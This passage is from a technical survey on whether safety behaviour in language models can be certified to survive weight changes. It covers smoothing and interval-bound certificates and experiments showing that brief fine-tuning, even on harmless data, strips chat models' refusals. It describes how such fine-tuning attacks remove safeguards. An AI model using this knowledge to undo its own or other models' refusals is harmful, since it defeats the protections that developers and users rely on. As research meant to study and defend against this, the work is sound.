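In Bansal and colleagues' watermark experiment, the smoothed network still labelled 100% of the trigger images as the owner intended after 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the lower learning rate. Without noise, the same network labelled only 9.4% of them that way, compared with 17.2% for a network with an ordinary watermark. The weights had moved well beyond the certified radius, so the smoothed network did far better than the certificate guaranteed. But a different attack, which trained the network to reproduce its own outputs while penalising large weights, reduced the smoothed accuracy to zero.

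The noise must be fresh because the theorem's comparison of the two clouds assumes that the update does not depend on the noise draw. If a developer released a single noisy copy, someone could fine-tune it and adapt the update to its particular noise. The isoperimetric argument showed that almost every noisy copy is within a few σ of an unsafe one, so an update of that size could make the released copy unsafe.

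A model can have a smoothed score of 0.9 on 500 prompts even if it always complies with 50 of them. After an update just inside the certified radius, it could fail on almost half of the prompts without violating the guarantee.

The developer can get a stronger bound by applying the theorem to each prompt separately. Suppose the smoothed model refuses 450 prompts with probability 0.99 and the other 50 with probability 0.09, so that the average is 0.9. After an update of length 1.28σ, the bound computed from the average alone is 0.5. The separate bounds are 0.852 for the first group and 0.004 for the second, and their average is 0.77. This method requires enough noise draws to estimate the refusal rate on every prompt, and the bound is still too weak to be useful for an update of length 24σ.

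Chen and colleagues also try to extend the guarantee to altered prompts. A model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table of weights called the embedding matrix, so replacing a token has a similar effect to changing its list in the table. If the original token and its replacement have similar lists, the weight bound suggests that the score changes little. Only a small fraction of possible replacements are that close, such as "hi" with and without a space before it. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that change how the text splits into tokens.

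### Whether ordinary fine-tuning is milder than the worst case

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the fine-tuning runs they measured fall outside the guaranteed region. They argue that the bound covers the worst direction, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow, so ordinary fine-tuning can safely go much further. They also argue that fine-tuning on harmless data should do less damage than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. If so, the relevant limit would be 251, the length of the noise that the model survives, instead of the bound of 0.0038.

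Their results support the first part of the reply. The distance from the original to the 1M version is 40,000 times the certified radius. Yet moving the weights towards that version preserved safety about as well as moving them in a random direction, so the bound is far too pessimistic for that update.

The comparison with random noise fails in the paper's own experiments. These fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on the text it had originally learned from, where a higher loss means worse predictions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.64 with an update of length about 2.3, while random noise needed a length of about 225 to raise it to 3.68. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, raised the loss to 3.51 with an update of length 0.56. Per unit of length, fine-tuning on harmless data therefore raised the loss at least about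 a hundred times as much as noise did. These figures measure general ability in a small model, not refusals, but they contradict the argument that fine-tuning should do less damage than noise because it has a good purpose.

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data from AdvBench for ten steps, its safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the update, while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. The AdvBench update they list is 0.071 long, and random noise of that length would change each weight by less than 0.000001. If that update comes from the run in which safety collapsed, the certified radius is too short by a factor of at most 18 for this kind of fine-tuning, compared with at least 40,000 for the 1M version. The comparison is approximate, because Chen and colleagues measured the collapse without adding noise and the certificate covers only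 the smoothed model.

The noise length of 251 is also not a general limit on how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Chen and colleagues list a model distilled from DeepSeek (trained to imitate its answers) that is 359 away from its starting point, even though they conclude that common fine-tuning stays within 251. Updates much shorter than 251 can be dangerous too. Qwen2.5-7B is only 26 away from its base model, so an update about a tenth as long as the noise could undo all of its post-training, including whatever taught it to refuse.

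## Certifying a region of weights by propagating intervals

Interval bound propagation certifies the ordinary model, whereas randomized smoothing certifies one that adds fresh noise before each answer. The developer gives every weight a range of values, forming a box around the current weights, and then calculates a range for every number the network computes. If the range of the output margin stays above zero, every setting of the weights inside the box gives the same decision.

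The calculation needs three rules. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the new range runs between the function's values at the two ends. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a version that stores the centre and half-width of each range and takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

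### A two-layer example

As an example, suppose a network has the input (1, 2), two hidden ReLU units and one output, the margin for refusing. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 0.5, so its value is 2. The second has weights 2 and −0.5, so its value is 1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2 − 1 = 1.

Now let each of the six weights move by up to 0.1. The first hidden unit is lowest at 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7 and highest at 1.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.3. The second ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 by the same calculation. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lowest possible margin is

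0.9 × 1.7 − 1.1 × 1.3 = 0.10,

and the highest is 1.90. The margin stays positive, so the network refuses at every point in the box.

If each weight may move by up to ε, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 1 − 9ε, so the certificate holds for every ε below 1/9, or about 0.11. This limit is exact because each weight enters the calculation only once and all six can take their worst values at the same time.

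### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In a deeper network, one hidden value reaches the output by several routes, and intervals do not record that these routes start from the same value. Suppose the two hidden values are h₁ and h₂, and the next layer has fixed weights and computes a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. The layer after that computes a − b, which equals 2h₂ and so lies between 1.4 and 2.6.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of 2.4 to 3.6 for a and 0.4 to 1.6 for b, so its range for a − b is 0.8 to 3.2, twice as wide as the true range. For a − b to be 0.8, h₁ would have to be 1.7 when computing a and 2.3 when computing b. Each further pair of layers like this doubles the ratio of the computed width to the true width, so ten pairs without ReLU between them would give a range 1,024 times too wide. Bounds that multiply the norms of the layers become loose for a similar reason.

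Averaging over a test set adds a different error. Suppose the network misclassifies one of two test images only if a certain weight rises by 0.1, and the other only if the same weight falls by 0.1. No setting of the weight causes both errors, so the worst accuracy is 50%. Interval bounds use the worst weights for each image separately, so they count both images as misclassified and certify an accuracy of only 0%.

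### The search for a large safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use these bounds to find a box of weights within which any update is safe. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weights that contains the current ones and in which the expected error, or another chosen score, stays at or below a threshold δ. A region containing only the current weights meets this definition but allows no updates, so they look for the largest such region. That problem is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so they search over boxes, with a separate lower and upper limit for each weight.

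The search maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on the average error in the box),

where λ is a penalty that the search also adjusts. Each round changes λ and then the limits of the box. While the error bound exceeds δ, λ rises until shrinking the box pays off. When the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. This alternation is called primal-dual optimization. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives the search no slope to follow, so the method uses the probability of the correct class during the search. It then computes the final certificate from accuracy itself, because the last step of the search may slightly violate the limit.

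The biggest box is often not the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. The search kept widening the ranges for weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that affect it most stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search. When an update arrives, they choose the box closest to it or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

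Projection can then make any update safe by moving each weight to the nearest value in its range. If the range is 0.48 to 0.53 and fine-tuning would set the weight to 0.60, projection sets it to 0.53. The guarantee holds for any training method and any training data, including data chosen to do harm. But someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the projection, so a publisher would need proof that a third party's update stayed inside the box. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer projects onto the overlap of the boxes for those tasks.

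### What the correction for a finite test set requires

The developer tests only a sample of inputs, so the certificate needs the safety margin described in the opening section. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.048 for 1,000 examples and a 1% risk of failure. One margin is enough for the whole box because, for a fixed box, each example has a single worst-case error, and the inequality applies to the average of those errors.

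This reasoning holds only if the developer chooses the box without looking at the examples used for the certificate. If a search adjusts the box to fit 1,000 examples, the developer needs fresh ones for the final check. A developer who saves ten boxes also has to divide the 1% risk among them, as with ten noise levels, which raises the margin to 0.059.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires a score with known limits, such as accuracy, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cut off extreme values when the loss is unbounded. The examples must be independent draws from the distribution that the guarantee describes, so a safety benchmark of hand-picked harmful prompts would support a guarantee about those prompts, but not about the requests that users send.

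### Experiments on digits, photographs and hate speech

Split-MNIST divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which a network learns one after another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and let all its weights move within the box. In the easiest version, each test image comes with a label identifying its task, and every method designed to prevent forgetting preserved performance on earlier tasks. In the hardest version, the network has to choose among all the digits seen so far, and accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method stayed competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

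The results improved when the method stored 15,000 old images, which let it recompute the box around its latest weights. It then outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also stores examples, in the hardest version.

For Split-CIFAR10, which divides ten classes of small photographs in the same way, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task and then froze nearly all of it. The main text says they tuned only the final linear layer, but the appendix describes a small multi-layer classifier on top of the ResNet's output. The method was again competitive. It was more accurate than the alternatives when the task was to tell animals from other objects as new kinds of each appeared, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved.

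The experiments closest to AI safety concern hate-speech detection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five language models, including OpenAI's 3-large, to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a linear layer on these embeddings to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then computed a box that protects accuracy on Jigsaw and updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The certificates guaranteed that the updated classifiers would keep much of their accuracy on Jigsaw, often with a small loss of accuracy on the new dataset. In a similar experiment, they adapted a classifier of positive and negative reviews from English to other languages.

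When only one linear layer can change, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the margin for each text, so these guarantees avoid the looseness that comes with depth. The only remaining error comes from averaging over texts.

The certificates cover only small classifiers that read fixed embeddings from language models. They give no bound on how far refusals could weaken if someone fine-tuned a language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that their framework could in principle handle models of any size, but they acknowledge that the bounds loosen with depth and width. Weight ranges in the early layers widen the output most, so in a deep network the search may leave those layers almost no room to change.

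### Looking ahead at future data

A certified box can protect performance on the old task and still prevent the model from learning the new one. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, accuracy on the second task was 0.20 with an ordinary box. After the first task, the network is so confident in the first two digits that its weights have to move a long way before it predicts any other digit.

If the developer has a small sample of the next task's data, the search can widen the ranges of the weights that matter most for that task and freeze the others. Freezing half the weights raised second-task accuracy to about 0.36, and freezing 82.5% raised it to 0.73. Freezing 95% left too few weights free, and accuracy fell to about 0.06. Two measures of a weight's importance gave almost the same average accuracy, but results varied widely between the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18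 at the best setting.

Without future data, the search can only freeze the weights that matter most for the old task, and the best accuracy was 0.39. If the developer guesses wrongly about the next task, the box is less useful, but the certificate for the old task is still valid.

### InterContiNet and boxes that shrink with each task

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of training inside certified boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight a centre and a radius. For each task, it first trains the centres, then sets the radii as large as the previous box allows and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. Each new box lies inside the previous one, so all earlier guarantees still hold.

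In one test, the network classified 95.3% of the first task's examples correctly, and the chosen share was 95%. This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, throughout later training. Actual accuracy can be far higher than the guarantee. With a share of 5%, the guaranteed accuracy was below 5%, but the network kept more than 90% accuracy on the first task.

The guarantee covers only the training examples. It also doesn't cover networks that use batch normalization, a common component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can predict how those averages will change. On the easiest version of Split-CIFAR10, InterContiNet reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a method that gives no guarantee.

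Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for accepting any valid box instead of looking for a large one. They found that its boxes tended to collapse, and that its published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) tried to make the search easier by applying the ranges to a short list of numbers, from which a second network generates the weights. They report much better accuracy than InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider HINT's guarantee not strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits changes to the second network.

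### Adding up safe boxes in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses boxes to bound the probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe. The method repeatedly draws a setting of the weights, builds a box around it and checks the box by interval propagation. It then merges overlapping boxes and adds up the probabilities of the safe ones, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe draw. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), by the same researchers, also adds up the probabilities of boxes that are certainly unsafe, which gives an upper bound.

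Unlike a noise test, the bound needs no confidence level. It also covers a whole region of inputs as well as a region of weights. For a small network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, Wicker and colleagues certified probabilities between 0.970 and 0.9999 for four safety properties, in about two minutes or less. Replacing the two ends of each range with two linear functions, which follow the network more closely, raised the lowest probability to 0.980 but took about five times as long.

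Boxes work poorly for Gaussian noise on a very large model. To contain 90% of the noise draws for seven billion weights, a box must let every weight move by about 6.7 standard deviations either way. Narrower boxes contain almost none of the draws, because the probabilities for individual weights multiply. At σ = 0.001, where most noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B kept their safety score, the 90% box would include updates with a Euclidean norm above 500 and the most damaging combination of signs. It would almost certainly contain unsafe settings and fail the check, even though most random draws are safe.

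### ModelStar and shared sources of error

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loosening by tracking where each error comes from. In the example above, the hidden values become h₁ = 2 + s and h₂ = 1 + t, where s and t lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Then a = 3 + s + t and b = 1 + s − t. Subtracting b from a cancels s and leaves 2 + 2t, which gives the exact range of 1.4 to 2.6. A set written in this form, as a centre plus variables with linear limits, is called a star set.

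For a fixed input and one altered layer, the star set describes that layer's possible outputs exactly. The description becomes approximate at each later ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Altering two layers also produces products of variables, which the method replaces with looser linear bounds. The extra precision takes time because the method solves many small optimization problems at each ReLU layer.

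Zubair and colleagues measure a weight change as a percentage of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weights. They tested a six-layer digit classifier in which every weight in the first layer could change by up to 0.03% of this range. Their method, ModelStar, certified 189 of 200 images, while the earlier method of Weng, Zhao and colleagues, which propagates linear bounds, certified 52.

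*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) relates such changes to rounding. Rounding to 8 bits moves a weight by at most 0.2% of the range. For changes of up to that size in the fourth layer, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 images and the earlier method certified 13. The largest change in this test, 0.4%, corresponds to rounding to 7 bits. Rounding a whole layer to 4 bits with one evenly spaced grid can move a weight by 3.3% of the range, about eight times the largest change tested. Practical 4-bit formats reduce this error by using separate grids for small groups of weights.

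### Certificates for rounded networks

*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest difference between a network and any rounded version of it, up to a chosen rounding size. A developer can therefore obtain the guarantee before choosing a rounding method. The paper also uses interval bounds during training, which makes the finished network less sensitive to rounding.

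Many quantized networks round the signals that pass between layers as well as the weights, so a certificate for the weights alone may not be enough. *QEBVerif* (2022) handles these fully quantized networks by bounding how far their outputs can differ from the original network's over a region of inputs. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that networks proved robust to altered inputs can become vulnerable after rounding, and they certify the rounded network itself.

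Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, allow the two networks to disagree and correct the disagreements during use. They compute a limit on how confident the classification can be when the networks disagree, so only answers below that limit can need correction.

### The size of the networks certified

| Method | Largest network | Weights that may change | Size of change certified |
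|---|---|---|---|
| Locally invariant domains, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | ResNet18 | The classifier at the end | A separate range for each weight, found by the search |
| InterContiNet, Wołczyk and colleagues | AlexNet, an early image classifier | All | A separate range for each weight, shrunk after each task |
| Bayesian certificates, Wicker and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 512 units, almost a million parameters | All | A chosen multiple of each weight's variance |
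| ModelStar, Zubair and colleagues | VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers | One layer of 102.8 million weights | 0.01% of the layer's weight range, for 15 of 20 images |
| Rounding certificates, Dang and colleagues | Classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs | All | Any rounding up to a chosen size |

The VGG19 result covers more weights than any other in the table, but it allows changes to only one layer near the end of the network. Allowing changes of 1% in that layer increased the checking time to about two hours per image. Tumlin and colleagues have begun extending star sets to transformers, but their software does not yet support attention or models that generate text one token at a time.

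## Why fine-tuning removes safety behaviour that random noise leaves intact

Interval certificates do not yet scale to networks the size of a chat model, so the evidence on fine-tuned chat models comes from experiments. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early results. Five passes through ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate less, from 5.5% to 31.8%, in a different chat model. Chen and colleagues, who quote both results, identify that model as Llama-2-7B.

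Newer models can lose refusals just as quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on 100 random Alpaca examples for only 25 gradient steps (five passes in batches of 20). Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned the same two models on Dolly, a similar collection. The last two rows of the table show results from Bach and colleagues, and the other rows show results from Guo and colleagues.

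| Model and method | Harmless training data | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank adapter | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank adapter | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank adapter | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 9.1% |
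| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 100 Dolly examples | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 Dolly examples | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,000 Dolly examples | 2.1% | 12.7% |

The two studies' results for Dolly differ widely. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times higher and a different set of harmful prompts, and either could explain much of the gap. Their fine-tuning also damaged abilities unrelated to safety. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen lost only five points after 100 examples, so its results are better evidence that refusals can disappear while other abilities survive.

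A model can refuse every test request and still lose much of its safety behaviour when fine-tuned. Guo and colleagues trained extra refusals into two versions of Llama, using 256 examples for one and 10,000 for the other, until neither complied with any test request. After both were fine-tuned on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 85.7% for the first version and 59.6% for the second.

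How much safety behaviour fine-tuning removes also depends on the model. In tests reported in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training all the weights on 100 school maths problems raised the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B. Training an adapter instead of all the weights did not reliably preserve safety. An adapter trained on risky financial advice raised the Llama model's score to 4.71, compared with 3.82 when all its weights were trained.

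Fine-tuning removes more safety behaviour when harmful examples are mixed into the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, trained adapters for Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, with different proportions of harmful examples mixed in. The share of unsafe answers to malicious instructions was 2.4% with no harmful examples, 16.4% with 5% and 46.8% with 20%.

### How a short trained update can outdo long random noise

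Random noise spreads its squared length evenly over all directions in weight space. In a model with seven billion weights, noise with σ = 0.003 has a total length of 251. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions, the noise moves the weights only about 0.003 × √1,000, or 0.095, within them. A trained update of length 0.095 could move the weights just as far if it lay entirely within those directions.

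Gradients tend to concentrate in this way. The final matrix W turns a vector z into logits. For one training token, the gradient with respect to W is e zᵀ, where e lists the errors in the predicted probabilities, so a gradient step of size η subtracts η e zᵀ from W. On another prompt, with vector z′, the logits then change by −η e (z · z′). Training on a harmless prompt therefore changes the logits on a harmful one in proportion to the dot product of their vectors, which may be large at the point where the answers begin.

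In the earlier one-layer example, z had a length of 64 and the refusal margin was 5. Suppose fine-tuning on harmless prompts raises the logit of a compliant opening and lowers that of a refusal by the same amount, and the vectors for harmless and harmful prompts have a cosine of 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). An update of length 0.11 then removes the whole margin. Random noise in the same matrix would need a length of about 630 for a typical draw to shift the margin by 5.

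The difference between fine-tuning and random noise grows with the number of steps. Taking 25 equal steps in the same direction moves the weights 25 step lengths from the start, while taking them in independent random directions moves the weights only about five.

### Equal steps along different directions

To separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its length, Chen and colleagues rescaled several weight updates for Qwen2.5-7B to the length of random noise and measured the model's abilities as its weights moved in each direction. The worst-case direction destroyed every ability, while the direction towards the developer's own long-text version did about as little damage as a random one. In the Alpaca direction, abilities held over a shorter distance than under random noise and then declined more sharply. In the AdvBench direction, only safety collapsed, because the model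 had quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is".

Rescaling makes the comparison fair but moves the model far from any weights that training produced. Chen and colleagues' table for a random direction uses steps of 0.0005 per weight, so each step has a length of about 42. If they used the same grid here, the first point on the AdvBench line is almost 600 times as far from the starting model as the AdvBench update they list. The curves show which directions are dangerous, but not how safe the fine-tuned models are.

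Chen and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues computed one gradient direction from this insecure code and another from secure answers to the same requests. The basin for general knowledge was equally wide along both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower along the insecure one, which is consistent with a model losing its refusals while keeping its abilities. They tested only one model and measured its responses to harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues' main finding concerned answers to innocent questions.

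Yang and colleagues defined the alignment direction in Llama-2-7B as the weights of the safety-trained model minus those of its unaligned counterpart. The model stayed safe over a wide range along this direction, but safety fell sharply along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and they concluded that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction, rather than along it, endangers safety.

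That conclusion is too broad, because random noise is also almost entirely perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the model tolerates a great deal of it. The reported random baseline is also puzzling. Its cosine is 0.0085, whereas a random direction among seven billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Averaging over much smaller blocks of weights might explain the difference.

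A guarantee based only on the length of an update has to hold for the worst of these directions. The explanations below differ on which other properties of an update a guarantee would have to be based on.

### Curvature that bends the path of training

Refusals may depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can change. Springer, Lee and colleagues prove a version of the claim that random updates miss these sensitive directions, but they argue that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can still reach them. Even when the first step of training is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn later steps towards them.

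The measure of safety here is the average log-probability of a reference set of good answers. The Fisher information matrix F describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. If the original model reproduces the reference answers' distribution exactly, a small update Δθ lowers the measure by about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. For an update of length η in a random direction, in a model with n weights, the expected drop is η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, which is tiny if only a few eigenvalues are large.

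Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, H the matrix of its second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The alignment instability condition has three requirements:

- Sensitivity is concentrated: the d largest eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- Training starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
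- Curvature pushes it towards them: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

After training for a time t with very small steps, the weights have moved by −tg + (t²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms. The second term moves the weights in the sensitive directions, while the first barely does. Measured with F, the movement in those directions is at least γt²/2 − εt, minus a term of order t³. Safety loss grows with the square of this movement, which gives the paper's main prediction that the loss grows as t⁴.

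A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a + ab and the safety loss 50b². The first gradient step changes only a, which has no effect on safety. But as a grows, the ab term pushes b down, so after training for a short time t, b is about −t²/2 and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. The safety loss rises from about 0.001 at t = 0.1 to about 0.3 at t = 0.4.

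The two bounds in the paper do not establish the t⁴ law alone. The quadratic formula for safety loss has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, and the weights move a distance roughly proportional to t. The error can therefore be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Proving the law also requires showing that this cubic term vanishes, as it does in the two-weight example. The lower bound also gives no information until t exceeds about 2ε/γ.

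Springer, Lee and colleagues say that the quartic law explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly. A quartic curve does stay flat and then climb steeply, but any pass/fail score also stays flat and then changes sharply when a margin shrinks steadily to zero. Direct overlap with the sensitive directions would cause a loss proportional to t², which is greater than a quartic loss at the start and so might better fit a collapse within a handful of steps.

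The experiments don't establish which mechanism is at work, because measuring the curvature term took too much computation. The estimated eigenvalues of F fall off steeply, partly because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. An overlap score, which applies an estimate of F to the finished update, mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones when all the weights changed. It failed for one Alpaca subset and showed no clear relation to harm for adapters. A high score means that the finished update lies in sensitive directions, whether the weights moved there directly or along a curve.

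*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines directional sensitivity as the change in safety score per unit of movement along a chosen direction. It can be measured by moving in a straight line from the original weights or by comparing checkpoints 150 steps apart in a real training run. A large difference between the two measurements would indicate that earlier training had changed how sensitive the model is to that direction.

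This argument doesn't affect a certificate that covers every update up to some length, because such a certificate holds regardless of how the weights reached their final values. It does cast doubt on checks that allow longer updates if the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions. Those checks would have to follow the whole path or test the finished update.

### A pull back towards pre-training

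Another explanation is that pre-training uses far more text than safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to revert to what they learned from the larger dataset. The paper calls this elasticity.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. In the paper's theorem, the model learns from a large dataset representing pre-training, a much smaller one representing safety training, and a still smaller third set representing later fine-tuning. As the third set grows, compression of the safety data worsens faster than compression of the pre-training data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. If pre-training used ten trillion tokens and safety training 100 million, the factor would be about 100,000. The paper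 compares this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

The theorem assumes that text contains only two kinds of token, that the datasets' probabilities follow a Pareto distribution (a few very common answers and many rare ones), and that the model compresses all the datasets jointly. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so the old datasets don't directly affect the weight updates, whatever their size. In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the model approached its pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models, although Chen and colleagues found that larger models withstand more random noise. Both findings can be true if resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to training.

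Bach and colleagues examined which training examples weaken safety most. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients raised attack success from 2.1% to 18.4%, while 3,000 examples with mid-sized gradients raised it to 5.8%. The large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, which differ sharply from the model's wordy style.

After training on the large-gradient examples, the models' output probabilities were also closer to the pre-trained model's. In Qwen, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pre-trained model was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the middling group. The large gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pre-trained weights than the middling ones did. In one set of final-layer weights, the average cosine with that direction was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for middling ones, even when measured on only the 1,000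 weights that alignment had changed most. There was no difference in the middle layers.

Yang and colleagues' cosines are also evidence that harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse the weight changes made by safety training. If it did, the two directions would be opposite, but they are perpendicular. Fine-tuning may restore some of the behaviour the model had before safety training without returning the weights to their earlier values.

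The elasticity theorem does not refer to the length of an update, so it cannot supply a certified radius. It does point to an upper limit on that radius. If the pre-trained model complies with harmful requests, the radius of any valid certificate for refusals must be smaller than the distance from the trained model's weights to the pre-trained weights, which is only 26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Safety in the first few tokens

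*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler explanation, based mainly on Llama-2 and Gemma models. Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue much as it would have without that training. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change those first few tokens to produce a long harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety is harder to circumvent if fine-tuning leaves their probabilities unchanged.

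Chen and colleagues' model learned from AdvBench to open its answers with "Sure, here is", which fits this account. A test by Guo and colleagues also fits it. After fine-tuning had broken the model's safety behaviour, they started each answer with a refusal phrase. This reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000, with no further change to the weights.

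Safety training can act deeper into an answer than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with training in stages. The models trained in stages also resisted attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer. This evidence concerns altered inputs, so it does not show that the deeper suppression would survive fine-tuning.

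When safety is shallow, the largest update that a size-based guarantee can cover depends mainly on the margins at a refusal's opening tokens. Large margins later in the refusal don't help if the model never starts refusing. Deeper safety could increase the guaranteed radius, because an update would have to overcome safety behaviour at many positions. This applies only if the guarantee covers the absence of harmful content rather than the exact wording of a refusal.

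### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer leads it to refuse. They converted the activations at each layer of Llama into token scores. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

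Speech models show a similar pattern. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful content raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harm but refused less.

Quick recovery also supports this view. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. A model that had lost all knowledge of harm would probably need more examples. But fine-tuning can teach a new behaviour as quickly as it removes an old one, so fast recovery doesn't prove that the original mechanism survived.

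In the same study, copying the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the broken one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This result is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Only a rescaling step and the final matrix come after that point, so the copy carries over nearly everything that determines the first token and would restore most of the margin wherever the damage was. Copying the state from earlier layers had much less effect, which is more useful because it suggests that much of the damage is in the later layers.

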